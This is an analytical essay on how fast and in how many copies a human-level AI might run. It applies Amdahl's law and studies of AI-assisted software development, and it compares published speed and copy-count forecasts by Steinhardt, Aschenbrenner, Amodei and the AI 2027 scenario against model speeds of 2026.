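Amdahl's law also applies when some of the time is spent waiting, with *p* as the share of time spent thinking and *s* as how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week thinking and half waiting for experiments. At 5 times human speed, the same work takes 24 hours. At 125 times, it takes 20.2 hours, and even infinite speed would only double her output. Going from 5 to 125 times human speed raises output by 19%.

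A fast copy could start other projects while it waited, but it wouldn't get the first result any sooner. The 125 slower copies could wait for 125 experiments at once. Either arrangement needs enough equipment to run the experiments at the same time. If the laboratory's machines are already busy around the clock, more thinking helps only by improving the choice of experiments.

Software companies offer evidence of what happens when the thinking gets faster and the rest of the work doesn't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average active developer went from making 21.2 a month in early 2025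 to 44.3 by April 2026. The paper attributes a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI itself, but can't determine the exact size because developers chose when and how much to use it.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. If the company had insisted on the old ratio, its output could have risen by only half. Instead, it let the share of pull requests that a person looked at fall from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fall from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, though this measure would miss many kinds of fault.

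The extra AI work also brought diminishing returns. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The typical pull request grew larger over the study, so the count understates the added work, but by far too little to explain the difference between the two increases.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more sets of changes (*commits*) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more finished versions (*releases*).

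Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, the output of a stage is

(½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *c* is the output of the previous stage and *h* is human effort, both measured relative to their starting levels. If human effort stays the same, an unlimited supply of code raises the output of the stage by only 26%.

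These studies describe AI that speeds up part of a job while people do the rest. A human-level AI could also review the code and prepare the releases, which would remove many human bottlenecks if companies let it do that work. Customers would remain a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen on any of the four.

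### Switching between speed and copies

A company with flexible hardware can switch between the two arrangements during a project. Suppose that 10% of the 625-week project has to happen in sequence and the rest can be shared. One fast copy could finish the sequential part in half a week, and 125 slower copies could then finish the rest in 0.9 weeks. The project would take 1.4 weeks, compared with 5 weeks for the fast copy alone and 13.4 for the slower copies alone. This works best when the sequential part comes in one piece, as when one copy designs a program and many copies then write its files. If the two kinds of work alternate every few minutes, the company would have to keep some hardware ready for each.

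Speed helps most with a long proof, or with tracking down a fault when each test determines what to try next. It also helps with urgent decisions when the relevant facts are already available. Many copies are better for work that comes in separate pieces, such as the files in the Bun translation, and for problems where an automatic test can pick out one good answer from thousands of attempts. Neither would shorten a drug trial that follows patients for a year, though better thinking beforehand might reduce the number of trials needed.

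## Published forecasts of how fast human-level AI would think

A few forecasters have estimated both how fast a future AI would think and how many copies of it would run. In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, who proposed the rule for trading copies against speed, made such a forecast for a language model of 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave much larger numbers in June 2024, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a range that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in *Compute Forecast* where the scenario's numbers came from (Dean, 2025).

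| Forecast | Times human speed | Copies | Human yardstick | What the speed rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2023, for 2030 | 5 (range 0.5 to 20), or 125 at a fifth of the output | At least 1 million at human speed | 380 words a minute | Speeds in 2023, and trends in models and chips |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024, for about 2027 | 5, then 100 | 100 million human-equivalents, or 1 million copies at 100 times | 100 tokens (75 words) a minute | Projected numbers of chips and a steady cost per token |
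| Amodei, October 2024, for about 2027 | 10 to 100 | Millions | Reading and writing a page | Speeds of models in 2024 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025, for 2027 | 30 in March, 50 in September | 200,000, then 300,000 | 600 words a minute | Memory speed of an imagined chip |

### Steinhardt's model of 2030

Steinhardt took human thinking speed to be 380 words a minute, a figure from Korba. GPT-4 wrote at about that speed in April 2023. Steinhardt's median forecast was that AI in 2030 would think five times as fast as people, with a 50% chance that the figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times. He thought that range was probably too narrow.

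He expected larger models to be slower, especially if they had more layers, and he expected better chips and software to offset this. He thought companies would want their models to write faster than customers read, but he saw little practical benefit in going much beyond five times human speed. After more than ten hours looking at data on model sizes and chips, he was still very unsure which effect would be larger.

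The figure of 125 comes from Steinhardt's rule with *k* = 5, which multiplies the speed by 25. He warned against picturing the result as a sped-up human, because the model would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He guessed that it could work for several human-days before someone had to check or restart it. If that means three eight-hour days, a copy at five times human speed would need attention about every five hours, and one at 125 times would need it about every 12 minutes.

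### From training compute to human-years

Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from the computation used in training. A company that has trained a model owns or rents enough chips to run very many copies of it.

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The same amount of computation could therefore run about 9 × 10¹¹ passes, each producing one token. At Korba's rate of 500 tokens a minute, a person thinking continuously would need about 3,400 years to think that many tokens.

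Steinhardt combined two forecasts of the largest training run in 2030 to get 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. When developers follow the *Chinchilla scaling law*, a widely used rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data, model size grows with the square root of the compute. Each token from the 2030 model would then take about 180 times as much compute as one from GPT-3, and the compute used for training could generate about 180 times as many tokens. By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for its training compute, which adds another factor of four. Together, these factors give about 2.5 million human-years.

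Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of good text to train on. In the worst case he considered, the factor of 180 would fall to 8. If developers filled the gap with text written by models, the factor could rise to 300, because producing and filtering that text takes extra computation. He settled on a factor of about 100 and a final estimate of 1.8 million human-years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. His factors multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with his range.

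He wrote that copies running at five times human speed could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. *How much is 1.8 million years of work* converts that into about 40 million people working normal hours, nearly the whole labour force of Germany. A commenter there pointed out that learning may depend on serial thinking time or on experiments, in which case adding copies would stop helping.

The 2.4-month figure also depends on how long the training took. A copy that thinks five times as fast uses computation five times as fast, so speed alone doesn't finish the job sooner. If the company uses the same chips equally efficiently, work that needs as much computation as the training will take as long as the training did. GPT-3 trained for 35 days and GPT-4 for 95, so 2.4 months is reasonable. But elsewhere Steinhardt allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years. The chips from a run that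 long could support only 300,000 copies at five times human speed, and would need 1.2 years to do the work.

His faster version has a similar problem. He wrote that a fifth as many copies could run at 125 times human speed and do 360,000 years of work in three days. But by his rule, 1.8 million copies could be exchanged for only 14,400 at that speed. Those 14,400 copies would take 2.4 months to do that work. Finishing in three days would take about 25 times as many chips.

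### The 2030 forecast against the speeds of late 2026

Leading models have already reached Steinhardt's median forecast. GPT-6 Astra writes five to eight times as fast as Korba's volunteers talked to themselves, and Claude Opus 5.5 writes about 11 times as fast. Both speeds are within Steinhardt's range for 2030, which is more than three years away.

The comparison slightly overstates the models' speed, because Steinhardt meant the speed at which a company gets the most output from its chips, and commercial services give up some output to run faster. At the slow end of Shan and colleagues' curve, each user received about 25 tokens a second, or three times Korba's rate. By that standard, a median forecast of five times human speed for 2030 still looks sensible.

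The figure of 125 times looks too optimistic for a leading model. It corresponds to about 1,040 tokens a second, which only much less capable models have reached. TileRT's 494 tokens a second on GLM-5 is about 59 times Korba's rate. Extra speed has also cost more than Steinhardt's rule predicts. Under that rule, making a model 2.5 times as fast should raise the cost per token about 1.6-fold, but Anthropic charged six times as much for its fast mode, though some of that may be profit.

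### Amodei's page of text

Amodei based his range of "10-100x" on the models of 2024, which he said could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If a page has 500 words, a person reads it in about 100 seconds, so the model reads 50 times as fast. Someone typing 60 words a minute needs more than eight minutes to write it, so the model writes 25 times as fast. Both results fall within his range.

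The model wrote about 33 tokens a second. Korba's volunteers would have taken 79 seconds to get through 500 words of inner speech, so the model was only four times as fast as a person thinking rather than typing.

Amodei assumed that speeds would stay about the same. Larger models had slowed output and better chips had sped it up, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far. His assumption roughly held for the next year and a half, when leading models stayed at around 50 tokens a second.

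Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeated the range of 10 to 100 times human speed and the "millions of instances". He noted that such a system might have to wait for the physical world or for other software. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people thinking around the clock.

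### Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough to do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumed that a token from a leading model would keep costing about the same because better algorithms would offset the larger size of the models. He also assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which he called a rough order of magnitude. Steinhardt used a rate five times as high, so the same chips appear to replace five times as many people at Aschenbrenner's rate as at Steinhardt's.

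In Steinhardt's example, a company goes from about five times human speed to about 100 times by running one million copies. This fits his rule if the company starts with 100 million copies at five times human speed, or 500 million human-equivalents. If it starts with 20 million copies at that speed, or 100 million human-equivalents, the rule gives about 220,000 copies at 100 times human speed.

Aschenbrenner put more weight on better algorithms than on this exchange. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came out about a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast, and scored similarly on reasoning tests. He argued that if a few hundred people could achieve that in a year, automated researchers would find similar gains very quickly. He expected 100 million of them to be working at 100 times human speed soon after AI research became automated. But human developers have used most such gains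 to make models more capable rather than faster. Automated researchers might do the same, since a company racing its rivals may prefer a smarter model to a faster one.

### The imagined chip behind AI 2027

Dean supposed that the leading company would design its own chips for running models, each as large as 60 H100s, holding 17.8 terabytes and reading memory at 720 terabytes a second. The company would use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, the equivalent of 4,000 of these chips in early 2027 and 10,000 by the end of the year. Its models would start at 10 trillion weights and shrink to 2 trillion as algorithms improved.

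Dean calculated how 1,000 chips could run the most copies of the 10-trillion-weight model, and how they could run copies fastest. The chips run the most copies when each holds all the weights, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each, and the caches of 440 copies, which take up another 11 terabytes. Every pass reads all 16 terabytes, so each of the 440,000 copies generates 45 tokens a second. Copies run fastest when every ten chips share one set of weights and run ten copies. Each group of ten chips reads 5.3 terabytes per pass at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each of the 1,000 copies generates about 1,350 tokens a second.

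The fast extreme ignores delays from communication between chips. Under Erdil's formula, with 250 layers and ten chips, these delays would add about 4.3 milliseconds to a pass that otherwise takes 0.7, reducing the speed to about 200 tokens a second. Dean, however, thought they were unlikely to change his results much. Software like TileRT could recover some of the lost speed, and the delays matter less at the settings between the extremes.

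The assumption about hardware is reasonable. Early in 2027, the 4,000 chips would together read about 2.9 million terabytes a second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the total for all the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes a second in March 2026, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continues, Dean's company would need about 1% of the world total in March 2027.

How fast each copy runs depends more on what the company wants than on the chip. Dean "naively" supposed that the company would value speed and number of copies about equally. His figures don't agree with one another. His summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, while his table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or 32 times human speed. His text gives averages of around 300,000 copies and 20 times human speed. For the third quarter, the table lists 360 tokens a second, or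 27 times human speed, while *AI 2027* gives 50 times in September.

In the scenario, the 200,000 copies running in March 2027 do only as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders would at 30 times normal speed. A note added in July 2025 moved the median forecast for the first superhuman coder a year and a half later.

### The forecasts on one yardstick

The next table converts each forecast to tokens per second and divides the result by Korba's 380 words per minute. Amodei's row uses his figure for writing, at 500 words a page.

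| Forecast | Multiple as published | Tokens a second | Multiple of inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, at first | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Amodei, writing | 10–100 | 33 | 4 |
| Steinhardt | 5 | 42 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner, later | 100 | 167 | 20 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 17 | 230 | 27 |
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 30 | 400 | 47 |
| Dean, late 2027 | 32 | 430 | 51 |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 50 | 667 | 79 |
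| Steinhardt, fast version | 125 | 1,040 | 125 |

Aschenbrenner's hundredfold speedup is slower than the thirtyfold speedup in *AI 2027*, because the two forecasts use different baselines for human speed. Aschenbrenner's speed is also close to what customers can already buy, since Claude Opus 5's fast mode writes about 130 tokens a second. Steinhardt's median would be only about three times human speed on the *AI 2027* baseline.

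*AI 2027* is the forecast furthest from present practice. Its March figure requires leading models to become at least four times faster in about five months, while running 200,000 copies at once. TileRT exceeds 400 tokens a second on GLM-5, but it needs eight B200 chips for each copy. Running 200,000 copies that way would take 1.6 million B200s, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, while Dean sets aside the equivalent of 400,000 H100s. The model in the scenario is also much larger than GLM-5. The scenario therefore depends on new chips that can run fast copies with much less computing power.

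Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect research to speed up less than thinking does. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness forecasts only a decade of progress in algorithms in a year, even with a million times as much research effort, because the researchers would have to share limited computing power for experiments.

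### Whether buyers would pay for speed

Matthew Barnett predicted that the best AIs will stay within 10 to 100 times human speed because buyers prefer quality. Of these forecasts, only Steinhardt's fast version exceeds his upper limit on the common yardstick. Barnett mainly disputes the idea that AIs will get faster and faster because physics allows it. He argued that if physics also allows very large and capable models, developers will build those and accept the delay. He expected demand for models that solve harder problems to keep speeds down until at least shortly after AI has automated most human labour.

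His critic's reply depended on an economy that doubles every few weeks. At 3.5% growth a year, an economy doubles in about 20 years. One that doubled every four weeks would be changing about 260 times as fast, and would double in the month a manager might take to make a decision. In such an economy, a quick decision could easily be worth more than a slightly better one, but the first human-level AI would not face those conditions.

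The critic also predicted that in the near term people would often prefer models much faster than humans, and sometimes prefer speed to quality. Barnett agreed for some tasks, such as arithmetic, but not for running a company. Both have been partly right so far. For about two years leading models became more capable but hardly any faster, as Barnett would expect. Some customers do pay extra for a fast mode, but they get the same model, so they give up money for speed, not quality. If the first human-level AI is sold in the same way, its normal speed may be near the low end of these forecasts, with a faster version for customers who pay more.

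### How many copies run today

Anthropic's figure for September 2026 is about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal research platform. That is 15% of the number of copies in *AI 2027*'s scenario for March 2027. Agents spend much of their time waiting, and the 64 copies in the Bun translation each averaged only 11 tokens a second. At that average, 30,000 agents would produce about as much text as 40,000 people talking to themselves at Korba's rate.

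A company's customers can use far more copies of a model than its researchers do. Dean estimated that OpenAI's models wrote about a trillion tokens a day in 2024. At Korba's rate, 1.4 million people would have to think day and night to match that output. By this measure, OpenAI's models reached the equivalent of Steinhardt's million copies at human speed six years earlier than forecast. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, about 230,000 copies were writing at any moment.

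The 200,000 copies in *AI 2027* would together write 80 million tokens a second, about seven times OpenAI's estimated output in 2024. Dean expects the leading company to have 28 times as much computing power by early 2027 as it had in 2024, but to use only 6% of it to run these copies. The copied model would also need far more computation per token than the models that wrote most of OpenAI's text in 2024.
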